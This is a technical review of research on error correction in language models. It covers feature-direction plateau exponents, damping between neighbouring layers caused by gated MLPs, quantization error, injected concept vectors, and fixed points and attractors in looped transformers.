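Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions by averaging the differences between matched prompts. Fourteen represent concepts such as age, honesty and verb tense, ten represent natural languages, and nine represent programming languages. The analysis makes the two directions in each pair perpendicular. This would distort directions that overlap strongly, so the researchers kept only the 318 of 528 possible pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

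They compared these with two other kinds of candidate feature, the 33 most active directions of an SAE and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The comparison also included three controls: the directions along which activations vary most (PCA), the averaged differences between randomly paired activations, and random directions.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Median *p* |
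|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The comparison with the random-difference directions is the most informative, because those directions lack only the shared concept. The MELBO result is weaker evidence. Its interval almost reaches 2, and because MELBO searches for the most sensitive directions, it may tend to find ones more sensitive than their neighbours, whether or not they are features.

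The contrastive result held in five more models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of the response, and when they added the direction instead of rotating towards it. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these variations. The researchers tested the SAE directions only in Gemma.

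In a further experiment, they gradually turned the direction from each of 40 contrastive pairs towards a random one. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The effect therefore depends on the contrastive directions themselves and weakens as the direction moves away from them.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also applied the test to a version of the small denoising network described earlier. They fixed its connections at random and adjusted only the scale of its input and output. It had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Pairs of true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, with the highest values in the network with the most features. When the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

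Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the values near 2.3 in language models are probably lower bounds, since contrastive directions are unlikely to match the model's features exactly. They may be right, but accurate directions and weak correction would produce the same values. The toy network's neurons suppress small signals by design, so its exponent above 2 is unsurprising. The toy result mainly shows that the measurement works when feature-specific correction is present.

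The toy network also shows that extrapolating from pairs of features can be misleading. With 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at a distance of about 4.2 and an even mixture of two at 4.7, which agrees with the fitted exponent, *p* = 2.91. The response model predicts that a change spread evenly over *n* perpendicular features needs *n*^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times the distance for a single feature, or about 4 times when *n* is 8,192. Random directions, which are spread over all the features, needed only about 1.4 times the distance. Interference is usually spread over many features too, so the exponent for pairs may be a poor guide to how strongly a network suppresses it.

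### Conflicts with other ways of finding features

*Finding features in transformers*, an earlier update on the same project, reached a different conclusion about SAEs. It compared how much rotation individual directions needed to produce a response in Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. Contrastive directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin, needed much less than random ones. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the update treated as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model computes with.

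Both results can be right. The earlier experiment measured the sensitivity of each direction, while the later one used a superellipse to divide out that sensitivity and compare pure directions with their mixtures. An SAE direction can be more sensitive than its mixture with another SAE direction without being more sensitive than a random direction. The earlier experiment also mainly used the SAE directions most active on each prompt, while the later one used those most active across 10,000 passages.

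In a later note, Ferreira da Silva described a test that he and Heimersheim ran on the J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token and is meant to reveal which concepts a model is ready to put into words. They used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. By their test, the J-lens directions were not features, although contrastive directions in the same model were. Since the J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, they lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and their own test. They could not run a proper comparison in English because only one pair of English directions had low enough overlap.

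Directions that are not features can probably also pass the test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents as a way to find features without labelled examples. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. If the J-lens directions are real features, an exponent above 2 is not necessary either.

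### Learned robustness and the data manifold

One of the paper's two other explanations for its results is that plateaus reflect a general robustness the model learned in training, perhaps as broad basins in activation space. This is close to the original objection. It can explain why a model responds to a change of gender or wealth, since correct behaviour often depends on such things. It explains less clearly why a mixture of the two should need a larger push, since changing both also alters the meaning. The exponent therefore counts against the simplest form of the objection, in which later layers only read features linearly, but it does not rule out separate thresholds that training produced for some reason other than interference.

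The other explanation is that real activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that later layers return activations to this surface when they deviate slightly from it. The network would then correct errors without a fixed list of feature directions.

Finlayson and colleagues provide some evidence for such a return. Real activations usually grow longer as they pass through a layer. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance became shorter at many layers, which can happen only if a layer adds something that partly opposes them. At the best layer in each model, growth distinguished a real activation from a synthetic one in 96.5% to 99.7% of comparisons. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, they began to grow at rates similar to real ones. The researchers interpret this as the synthetic activations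 moving towards the regions that real ones occupy. The evidence is indirect because two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart.

They also mapped Llama's activation space using language directions as axes, and found that activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate regions of low sensitivity. This result fits either explanation, since the language directions may be features with their own thresholds or may simply point from one part of the manifold to another.

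A smooth manifold does not by itself explain an exponent above 2. If two small steps both stay on the manifold, a mixture of them does too, so there would be no reason to expect the network to suppress the mixture more than the pure steps. But the steps in these experiments are not very small. A 20° rotation moves an activation by 35% of its length, and over that distance the manifold may bend sharply or break into separate pieces.

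### Telling the explanations apart

Experiments could vary the number of features in a mixture. If the thresholds are independent, a change spread over ten or a hundred features should have to be longer than one spread over two. *Finding features in transformers* lists this scaling among its open questions. If the thresholds exist to suppress interference, the exponent should also depend on how crowded the features are. Training otherwise similar networks with different numbers of features would show whether the exponent rises with crowding, as it does in the toy network. General robustness gives no obvious reason to expect this rise.

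Another test would be to fit the exponent separately for each starting activation. The same directions should be favoured everywhere if features are fixed directions, but the favoured directions should vary between starting activations if the network instead returns activations to a curved surface. The published curves are medians over 30 starting activations, so they would hide any such variation.

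Researchers could also fit the surface directly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this in a 64-dimensional subspace, then moves activations between the average positions for two concepts, either along the surface or in a straight line. However, moving along the surface preserves prompt information outside the subspace, while the straight-line method replaces the whole activation. A fair test would hold that information fixed and compare two changes of equal length, one along a single feature but off the surface, and one that mixes several features but stays on it. The model should respond more strongly to the single-feature change if correction is specific to features, and to the mixed change if correction returns activations to the surface.

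## Layers that cancel earlier layers' output and injected changes

The plateau experiments did not establish whether later layers remove a disturbance from the residual stream or leave it there and respond to it less. Measuring single layers can help settle this by showing whether a layer's output opposes what is already in the stream. In many language models, layers regularly oppose the output of the layer just before them. Most of this opposition seems to shrink whatever the layer reads rather than correct mistakes.

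### Opposition between neighbouring layers

A layer's contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream, *c*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the stream before layer *i*. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of different layers by their cosine similarity,

cos(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) = *c*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ / (‖*c*ᵢ‖ ‖*c*ⱼ‖).

Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. It would be zero or positive if layers only added new information or reinforced what was there. Layers further apart mostly had values near or above zero. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

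If two neighbouring contributions are equally long and have a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. Most of the second contribution is at right angles to the first, so the layer mainly does something other than cancel. But −0.2 is still far from zero for a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Real contributions are concentrated in fewer dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers on different tokens and found that the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033. They count a cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

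OLMo 7B showed no sign of the pattern after 5% of its training, but the pattern had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary English words. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction is related to the use of context, since the meaning of a digit or a comma depends heavily on the surrounding text.

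### Scaling the previous layer's output

Two layers' contributions could point in opposite directions without the second layer responding to the first, for instance if both layers respond to the same token in different ways. To test for a response, Patrawala and colleagues added α*c*ᵢ to the next layer's input, with α ranging from −1, which removes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. The cosine fell roughly linearly as α rose, so the next layer opposed a larger contribution more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the cosine became positive, especially in earlier layers. The next layer then supplied part of the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair after ablation.

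The next layer therefore responds to the previous contribution, but the test does not show that it responds to that contribution specifically. The layer's input is the sum of everything earlier layers added, and a layer that shrank every direction in the stream would give a similar result.

To see whether the correction was selective, Patrawala and colleagues averaged the layer's Jacobian with its transpose, which keeps only the part of the response that points along or against a disturbance. If a small disturbance lies along an eigenvector of the resulting matrix with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies its component in that direction by 1 + λ. A λ of −1 removes that component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 enlarges it by half.

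Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions that carried the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution. In 50 cases with correction, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, while in 50 cases without it they clustered at 0. The researchers concluded that a layer removes some parts of the previous contribution and reinforces others. However, the 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of that contribution's variance. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, although 500 to 800 directions held 80% of the variance in a layer's contributions. The layer therefore seems to oppose many directions that the previous layer hardly uses.

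### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues hypothesize that one layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones after its attention has gathered more context. They call this propose-and-reject. For example, when the model processes "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They say they did not test this hypothesis.

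A simpler explanation might be that a layer deletes content the model needed only briefly, to make room for new features. But any later layer could do that, and it is not obvious why a model would write information that only one further layer can use. Normalisation might also be responsible. Each block reads a rescaled stream, so it lacks information about how large its contribution has to be and may add too much. The next layer may then remove the excess. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use different arrangements of normalisation and still show the pattern, so normalisation is less likely to be the whole explanation.

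The simplest explanation for this cancellation is that layers shrink nearly everything in their input. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this by replacing the previous layer's contribution with other vectors of the same length. They first removed each layer's average contribution and five dimensions that are large on every token, since these can dominate cosine similarity.

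In Llama-3.2-1B, the next layer cancels about a quarter of the previous layer's contribution. If that contribution were removed from its input, the next layer would still add 0.257 times the contribution in the same direction. Having the contribution in the input lowers this by 0.502, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan call the damping, so the net result is 0.257 − 0.502 = −0.245. The layer damps a random vector by about 0.43. At that rate, the net result for the real contribution would be about −0.17, or 70% of the actual cancellation.

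They also tried random vectors with the same covariance as the previous layer's contributions. These vectors lie in the directions the layer normally uses but carry no particular token's content. Damping the token's own contribution at the same rate as these vectors would produce 96% of the cancellation, so the remaining 4% is specific to that contribution. The table gives the same breakdown for the six models with the clearest cancellation.

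| Model | Any direction | Extra for the previous layer's usual directions | Specific to the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| OLMo-1B | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69% | 33% | −2% |

Before running the test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set a criterion for rejecting their claim that most of the cancellation is not specific to the contribution. The results met that criterion, because in three models with weak cancellation the rate for random vectors accounted for only 40% to 50% of the cancellation. But in those models the next layer damped vectors from the previous layer's usual directions even more than the real contribution, so the rest of the cancellation is not a response to the token's content either. The breakdown also depends somewhat on how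 the data is prepared. Without the initial removal, the share for random directions stayed similar in five of the six models in the table, but the share for the previous layer's usual directions stayed similar in only four.

Propose-and-reject also predicts that a layer will oppose the harmful parts of a contribution more than the helpful ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the MLP's part of each contribution into the outputs of single neurons, and labelled an output harmful if it raised the model's prediction error and helpful if it lowered it. The next MLP damped harmful outputs at nearly the same rate as helpful ones (0.98 to 1.02 times). The test was sensitive enough to find real rejection, since in all seven models it detected an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the strongest harmful outputs.

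This makes the earlier evidence for selectivity look weaker. As a control, Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the Jacobian analysis with the contribution from a different token in the same text. Strongly negative eigenvalues (below −0.75) were about as common as before (41%, compared with 37% in the original analysis). Clearly positive ones (above 0.25) fell from 29% to 16%, so reinforcement may depend more on content than removal does. Digits and punctuation had more cancellation in most of the models, but the share specific to the token was not consistently higher.

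The damping may still be partly selective. In three models, the next MLP damped output directions 4% to 14% more for words that did not fit the context than for words that did. The extra damping of the previous layer's usual directions may also remove content that was needed only briefly, but that can't explain the damping of random vectors, which never held anything useful.

### How a closed gate shrinks its input

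Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function called the gate, and multiplies the results. A common gate function is the SiLU, *t*/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). Unlike the ReLU, it gives small negative outputs for negative inputs. At *t* = −1, for example, its value is −0.27, so if the other reading is 2, the neuron outputs −0.54. If the neuron writes in the same direction as that second reading, it subtracts about a quarter of what it read.

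Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed (had an input of zero or less) at any one token. In more than half of the neurons in the layers they studied, the output direction pointed at least partly along the input direction. When closed, these neurons together accounted for most of the damping in all ten gated models. Setting the negative gate values to zero in one MLP of Llama-3.2-1B changed the average cosine from −0.22 to +0.03. In a longer experiment, they gradually removed the negative gate values from Qwen2.5-0.5B while continuing to train it. The cancellation disappeared and did not return, and the model's predictions became somewhat worse. Control models that kept the negative values but made equally poor predictions still had the cancellation.

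Models without gates can also shrink their input. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated models with 405 million parameters and found that 83% of the MLP neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half before training. This tendency appeared within the first few percent of training. A layer produces net cancellation only if this damping exceeds whatever else the layer adds along the same direction. In OLMo-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304 during training while the other additions changed little, and the cosine turned negative only after more than 33 billion tokens.

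This kind of damping differs from the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, which remove small errors and preserve large signals. Patrawala and colleagues' scaling test suggests a roughly proportional response, and a layer that shrinks everything by the same factor has no noise margin. Such a layer would also produce a straight line in the interpolation experiments, not a plateau with a sharp boundary. GPT-2 has plateaus even though Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in it, so plateaus and cancellation probably have at least partly different causes.

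Damping could still contribute to restoration if a layer also rebuilt the correct signal from other information. The Llama-3.2-1B figures are compatible with this. About 76% of the real contribution remains after the next layer, compared with 57% of a random vector of the same length, because the layer independently adds back some of the real contribution. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not test whether these additions preserve the differences between valid signals.

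### Damping and dilution

Rounding a model's weights is a way to test error correction with disturbances that nobody chose to match a feature. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the residual stream of Qwen3-32B with that of a copy whose weights are stored with 4 bits each. The rounding makes every layer of the copy slightly faulty, like the unreliable gates in von Neumann's circuits.

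Let *e* be the difference between the two streams before a layer, and δ the difference between the layer's contributions in the two models. After the layer, the squared length of the difference is

‖*e* + δ‖² = ‖*e*‖² + ‖δ‖² + 2*e* · δ.

If *e* has length 10 and δ has length 4, the difference grows to 10.8 when *e* and δ are at right angles, but shrinks to 9.6 when their cosine is −0.3. Dilution, in which a fixed difference becomes a smaller share of a growing stream, does not require δ to point partly against *e*.

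Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula that separates the two effects on the squared relative error. Over all 64 layers, opposition to the inherited error offset 63.4% of the error the layers added, and growth of the stream offset another 18.4%. In a model with random weights, the two effects together offset only 0.09%. When they removed the opposing part of the response in layers 17 to 48 without changing the response's overall length, the final relative error was 2.94 times as large. Opposition is therefore a major reason rounding does so little harm. But it only slowed the growth of the error, whereas a chain of digital gates would keep the error within a fixed limit.

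The stream's growth mattered mostly in the later layers. This fits *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which reports that layer contributions are nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle of a model and point increasingly along it towards the end. A contribution that points along the stream lengthens it more than an equally long one at right angles.

A disturbance that shrinks relative to the stream may therefore have been damped, diluted or both. Damping can be distinguished from dilution by measuring the absolute length of the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams, which dilution leaves unchanged. Testing whether a layer specifically cancels its neighbour's output requires comparing its response to that output with its response to other vectors of the same length. The cosine between neighbouring contributions cannot replace either measurement.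 OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, damps the previous contribution even though the cosine is slightly positive.

### Injected directions

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "origami" or "betrayal", to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and compared later layers with the same layers in a run without the injection. The cosine similarity between the two residual streams returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the injected direction decayed exponentially.

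The cosine result could come from dilution alone. If a difference of length 5 is at right angles to a stream that grows from length 10 to 50, the cosine rises from 0.89 to 0.995. The projection is better evidence because it is an absolute length, which the stream's growth does not affect, but it covers only one direction. Suppose the difference starts with length 1 along the injected direction, and later has a component of 0.3 along that direction and 2 at right angles to it. The projection has fallen by 70%, but the whole difference has roughly doubled in length. Layers that use a concept would probably turn it into other features in this way.

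Other results in the same study show that the model did use some of the injected signal. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to the correct sentence more than to any other. Information about the injection had therefore reached other tokens, where a projection measured at the injected sentence would not detect it.

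The model had much more trouble locating injections at later layers. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to the decay, which is doubtful because a late injection passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. Their other explanation fits better, that too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer. Because all the injected vectors represented concepts, the experiment does not show whether a random vector would decay faster or slower than a concept vector.

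### Activations moved to new points

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, made much larger changes to the same model. They took the plane defined by the two directions along which activations from all layers varied most, and laid a grid of points over it. They then replaced the model's activation at a chosen layer with the activation for each grid point, and checked whether later activations returned to their usual path in the plane. Activations recovered better from changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 than from changes at layers 0 and 31. After changes at layer 0, the paths varied widely and often ended far from normal, and changes at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect.

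The poor result at layer 31 is hard to interpret because this is the last layer, which leaves almost no room for recovery. Fernando and Guitchounts call it the penultimate layer, but numbering in this 32-layer model starts at 0. At layer 0, many of the grid's points are far from anything the layer normally receives, because the grid covers activations from the whole model. The better recovery in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how unusual each change was and how many layers remained.

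Each replacement also discarded everything about the original activation outside the plane, so a return to the usual path in those two dimensions does not show that the model recovered the information in the other 4,094. The test used only one prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the response to such large jumps may not represent the response to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs instead. A fairer comparison between layers would use changes of the same size relative to the stream, and measure the length of the difference across all dimensions after the same number of further layers.

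## Repeated passes and the claim that language models have attractors

A single pass through a standard transformer has no attractors in the strict sense, because no update repeats. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call the map from layer to layer non-autonomous, meaning that it changes at every step. But language models can loop in two ways. Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same block of layers many times, and any model that writes text token by token feeds each chosen token back in as input.

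### Concept attractors

Some researchers nevertheless use the word "attractor" for a single pass. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) proposes that the layers of a language model contract activations towards a separate attractor for each concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, a question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom have few words in common, but by layer 24 their activations lie close together and apart from those for questions about Star Wars or Harry Potter. Chytas and Singh average the activations for each fictional world and treat the average as its attractor.

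This shows that similar inputs end near each other, but the definition of an attractor requires more. All the prompts about Middle-earth contain clues to the same subject, so layers that detect the subject and write it into the stream would be enough to bring the activations together. Showing an attractor would require disturbing a single activation and checking that it returns.

Chytas and Singh also fit a map *h* ← *Mh* + *t* and apply it several times to carry early activations roughly to where the later ones lie. The fitted map contracts only because they required it to. A contracting map is also easy to find for any tight cluster. For example, a map that sends every input to the cluster's average contracts completely, and its error is no larger than the cluster's width.

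The layers also do not hold an activation in place once it reaches a cluster. The clusters appear at layer 18 for books, layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages, and the remaining layers then turn the activation into a prediction. By comparing activations with a stored average, Chytas and Singh could block questions about chosen fictional authors without retraining the model. This method would work with any well-separated clusters, whether or not they are attractors.

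### Clustering in idealised self-attention

Attention can have attractors if the same layer repeats indefinitely. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) analyses a simplified version with no MLPs and no learned weights. Each of *N* tokens is a vector of fixed length in *d* dimensions. At every step, a token moves 30% of the way towards a weighted average of the other tokens, then returns to its original length. Another token whose cosine similarity with the moving token is *q* gets a weight proportional to exp(β√*d* *q*), where β determines how sharply attention favours similar tokens.

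If two tokens *a* and *b* attend only to each other, one step (ignoring the rescaling) gives

*a*′ = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* and *b*′ = 0.7*b* + 0.3*a*.

Each step shrinks the difference between the two vectors to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its size, so about 1% remains after five steps. Their sum does not change. If a disturbance turns both vectors by the same angle, they stay aligned, and nothing turns them back. Gao and colleagues show that larger clusters behave in the same way. Deformations inside a cluster die out, but the whole cluster can rotate freely. This resembles the line attractor in the sentiment networks, because repeated attention corrects a token's position relative to its cluster but not the direction of the cluster itself.

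The clusters are stable only while they attend little to each other. How much they do depends on the overlap gap Δ, which is 1 minus the cosine with the nearest other cluster. Suppose 1,024 tokens in 1,024 dimensions are grouped into pairs, with β = 1 and the same cosine between all pairs. Each token then gives the tokens outside its pair a total of 1,022 × exp(−32Δ) times as much attention as it gives its partner. This ratio is about 0.0001 for a gap of 0.5, but 42 for a gap of 0.1. In any finite system, the remaining attention between clusters eventually merges them, although the time this takes grows exponentially with β√*N*Δ.

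A strong enough disturbance can also break up a large cluster. The outcome depends on β times the square of the disturbance's size. When this product is small, the random errors of many tokens cancel in the average and the cluster re-forms. When it is large, each token attends mainly to others that moved in a similar direction, and the cluster splits into many small ones. A larger β, which makes attention sharper, therefore isolates clusters better but lowers the size of disturbance from which a large cluster can re-form.

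### Looped transformers

Looped language models are the closest real equivalent. In most of them, a few ordinary layers read the input, a middle block repeats, and a few final layers produce the prediction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports running four such models for 128 passes and measuring how far each layer's output was from its value on the last pass. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use a loop all settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Once the first three settle, their layers still change the stream within each pass, but each layer's output is the same on every pass, so the stream repeats a fixed cycle.

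A loop that always settled at the same point would forget its prompt. The three models that settle avoid this by adding the input again on every pass. If one leaves out the nonlinear parts, the update is

*x* ← *Ax* + *Be*,

where *e* is the input. With *A* = 0.5 and *Be* = 1, a one-dimensional state ends at 2 wherever it starts, and with *Be* = 3 it ends at 6. The loop therefore erases its starting state but keeps the input. In several dimensions, the state settles if the spectral radius of *A*, the long-run factor per pass for the slowest-fading direction, is below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured values of about 0.5 in three converted models. Without the repeated input, *A* is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1.

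They also trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, setting this factor by hand. With a factor of 0.25, the model behaved consistently for up to 128 passes, but with a factor of 1, its activations kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers disagree on whether to train for fixed points at all. One practical test is to take the information that attention stores about earlier tokens on their last pass and use it on every pass, which should work if those tokens have settled. This substitution hardly affects Huginn's accuracy on maths problems, but Ouro's accuracy collapses.

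Training also affects how much extra passes worsen a model's predictions. Huang, Shi and colleagues always used five passes when training their models. When the training signal went back through all five, running 64 passes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25%. When it went back through only the last two, the increase was at most 2%.

### Solving for the fixed point

Instead of running a loop and hoping that it settles, a model can define its output as the fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, call networks of this kind Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output *y*₀. A smaller network *T* then refines it, and a numerical solver looks for a *y*\* that satisfies

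*y*\* = *T*(*y*\*, *y*₀).

The solver stops when another application of *T* would hardly change the result.

Training needs to know how *y*\* changes when a weight θ changes. In one dimension, with *y*\* = *f*(*y*\*, θ), differentiating both sides gives

d*y*\*/dθ = (∂*f*/∂θ) / (1 − ∂*f*/∂*y*).

If the slope ∂*f*/∂*y* is 0.5, the result is twice ∂*f*/∂θ. The factor of 2 is the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, where the last pass contributes 1, the one before it ½, and so on. This implicit gradient depends only on the fixed point, so the computer does not have to store the passes that led there.

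The formula also shows why the fading signal Wu and colleagues described is less of a problem here. The effect of the starting state fades, but the weights and the proposal act on every pass, including the last. For language modelling, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad kept only the last pass's contribution to the gradient. In a small test model, the full gradient lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and used 4.8 times as much memory.

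With 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for an ordinary transformer and 12.49 for Parcae. It needed 25% to 31% less training compute than Parcae across the sizes tested. A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of the very hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, but a version with 7 million solved only 54.3%, compared with 74.7% for an existing looped network of that size.

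These gains are not evidence that the model corrects errors as it runs. During training the proposal *y*₀ moves so close to the fixed point that reading the prediction directly from *y*₀ works almost as well, so the loop adds little once the model is trained. A solver can also find fixed points that aren't attractors. For example, it will find the fixed point of the update *y* ← 2*y* − 1 at 1, but repeating the update moves every other value away from 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training makes such points less likely because the implicit gradient becomes unstable as the slope approaches 1, and repeated passes through their trained model did gather at a single point.

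### Right and wrong fixed points

As in a Hopfield network, settling at a fixed point corrects errors only if that fixed point is the right one. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network that solves 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. On some puzzles, the network settled at a fixed point that gave a wrong solution. For one puzzle with both a right and a wrong fixed point, they started the network from many places on a plane around the two, and it moved towards whichever was closer. It reached the solution in one or two steps when it started near the right fixed point, but when it started near the wrong one, it stayed there for many steps or never left.

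This does test whether the state returns to a point, and it returned to both. Ren and Liu also counted the Sudoku rule violations in each intermediate grid. The count rose slightly and then fell to zero on the way from the wrong point to the right one. The wrong answer therefore resembles a local minimum of the energy in a Hopfield network.

The network had the opposite problem with easy puzzles. When only one row or one cell was missing, it often found the solution but then moved away from it, remaining stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%. Combining this change with voting across relabelled copies of each puzzle and several saved versions of the network raised that accuracy to 96.9%.

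Training can also make correct fixed points easier to reach. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a similar network from random starting states, with a little noise at each step. It solved 86.4% of the hard Sudokus after 16 rounds of updates, 93.0% after 64, and 99.8% when they also combined 128 restarts. With this training, choosing the run that had settled most completely was at least as accurate as a majority vote. Without it, the network also settled on wrong answers, so choosing this way could be less accurate than voting.

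A network can also linger near a wrong answer without being trapped there. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that looped networks spend long periods near saddles, which are fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. The answers decoded at these saddles are almost right, such as a maze route with a dead end or a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit. A tiny change in the starting state can send the network past a saddle or towards it, which can change the time to settle by orders of magnitude. The maps of settling time for each starting state are fractal, but on solved puzzles all the starting states reach the same answer, so they belong to one basin in the usual sense.

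Lai and colleagues also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations. At first it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers, and every small disturbance shrank. About 150,000 steps into training, the wrong points turned into saddles and accuracy jumped. Some disturbances now grew before fading. The network contracted most uniformly when it was settling on wrong answers, which is a reason not to treat contraction as a measure of good error correction.

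It is unclear how many failures come from true attractors. In *Resample the Answer* (2026), running the network for longer fixed most of its failures on Sudoku-Extreme, which suggests that it was slowly escaping saddles. But *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs for 51 cases in tiny Sudoku networks where a wrong attracting fixed point disappears when the input includes a guess about the solution. The guess was consistent with the solution in 42 of these cases, and 31 of those runs then ended at the correct answer.

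### Choosing a token as rounding

In text generation, the last layer's activation determines a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one token according to these scores. The next step starts from that token's stored vector, which is the same however close the scores were. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this as a reset. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, any error too small to change the choice disappears. For example, if the two best tokens score 5 and 3, an error must reduce the difference between their scores by more than 2 for the second to overtake the first.

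With sampling, a disturbance smaller than this margin can still change the chosen token. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the more likely of the two has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or 88%. A disturbance that narrows the difference from 2 to 1.5 lowers this to 82%. With the same random draw before and after the disturbance, the chosen token differs about 6% of the time.

Once an error changes which token is chosen, rounding makes the error permanent. A wrong token is as exact as a right one, and its vector doesn't show how close the decision was. The model cannot remove the wrong token, though it can write a correction later.

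The reset is also incomplete, because attention uses the activations at earlier tokens as well as the newest token. If a disturbance has altered those activations, attention at later positions still uses the altered versions, even when the disturbance did not change the chosen token.

### Reasoning in tokens and in vectors

Rounding discards useful information along with the errors. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out, a final activation may represent several plausible next steps, and choosing a token keeps only one. A method called Coconut avoids this by feeding the activation back in as the next input. It is uncertain how much this helps. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs that a model represents several next steps at once only when researchers trained it from scratch to reason in vectors, not when they adapted an existing language model.

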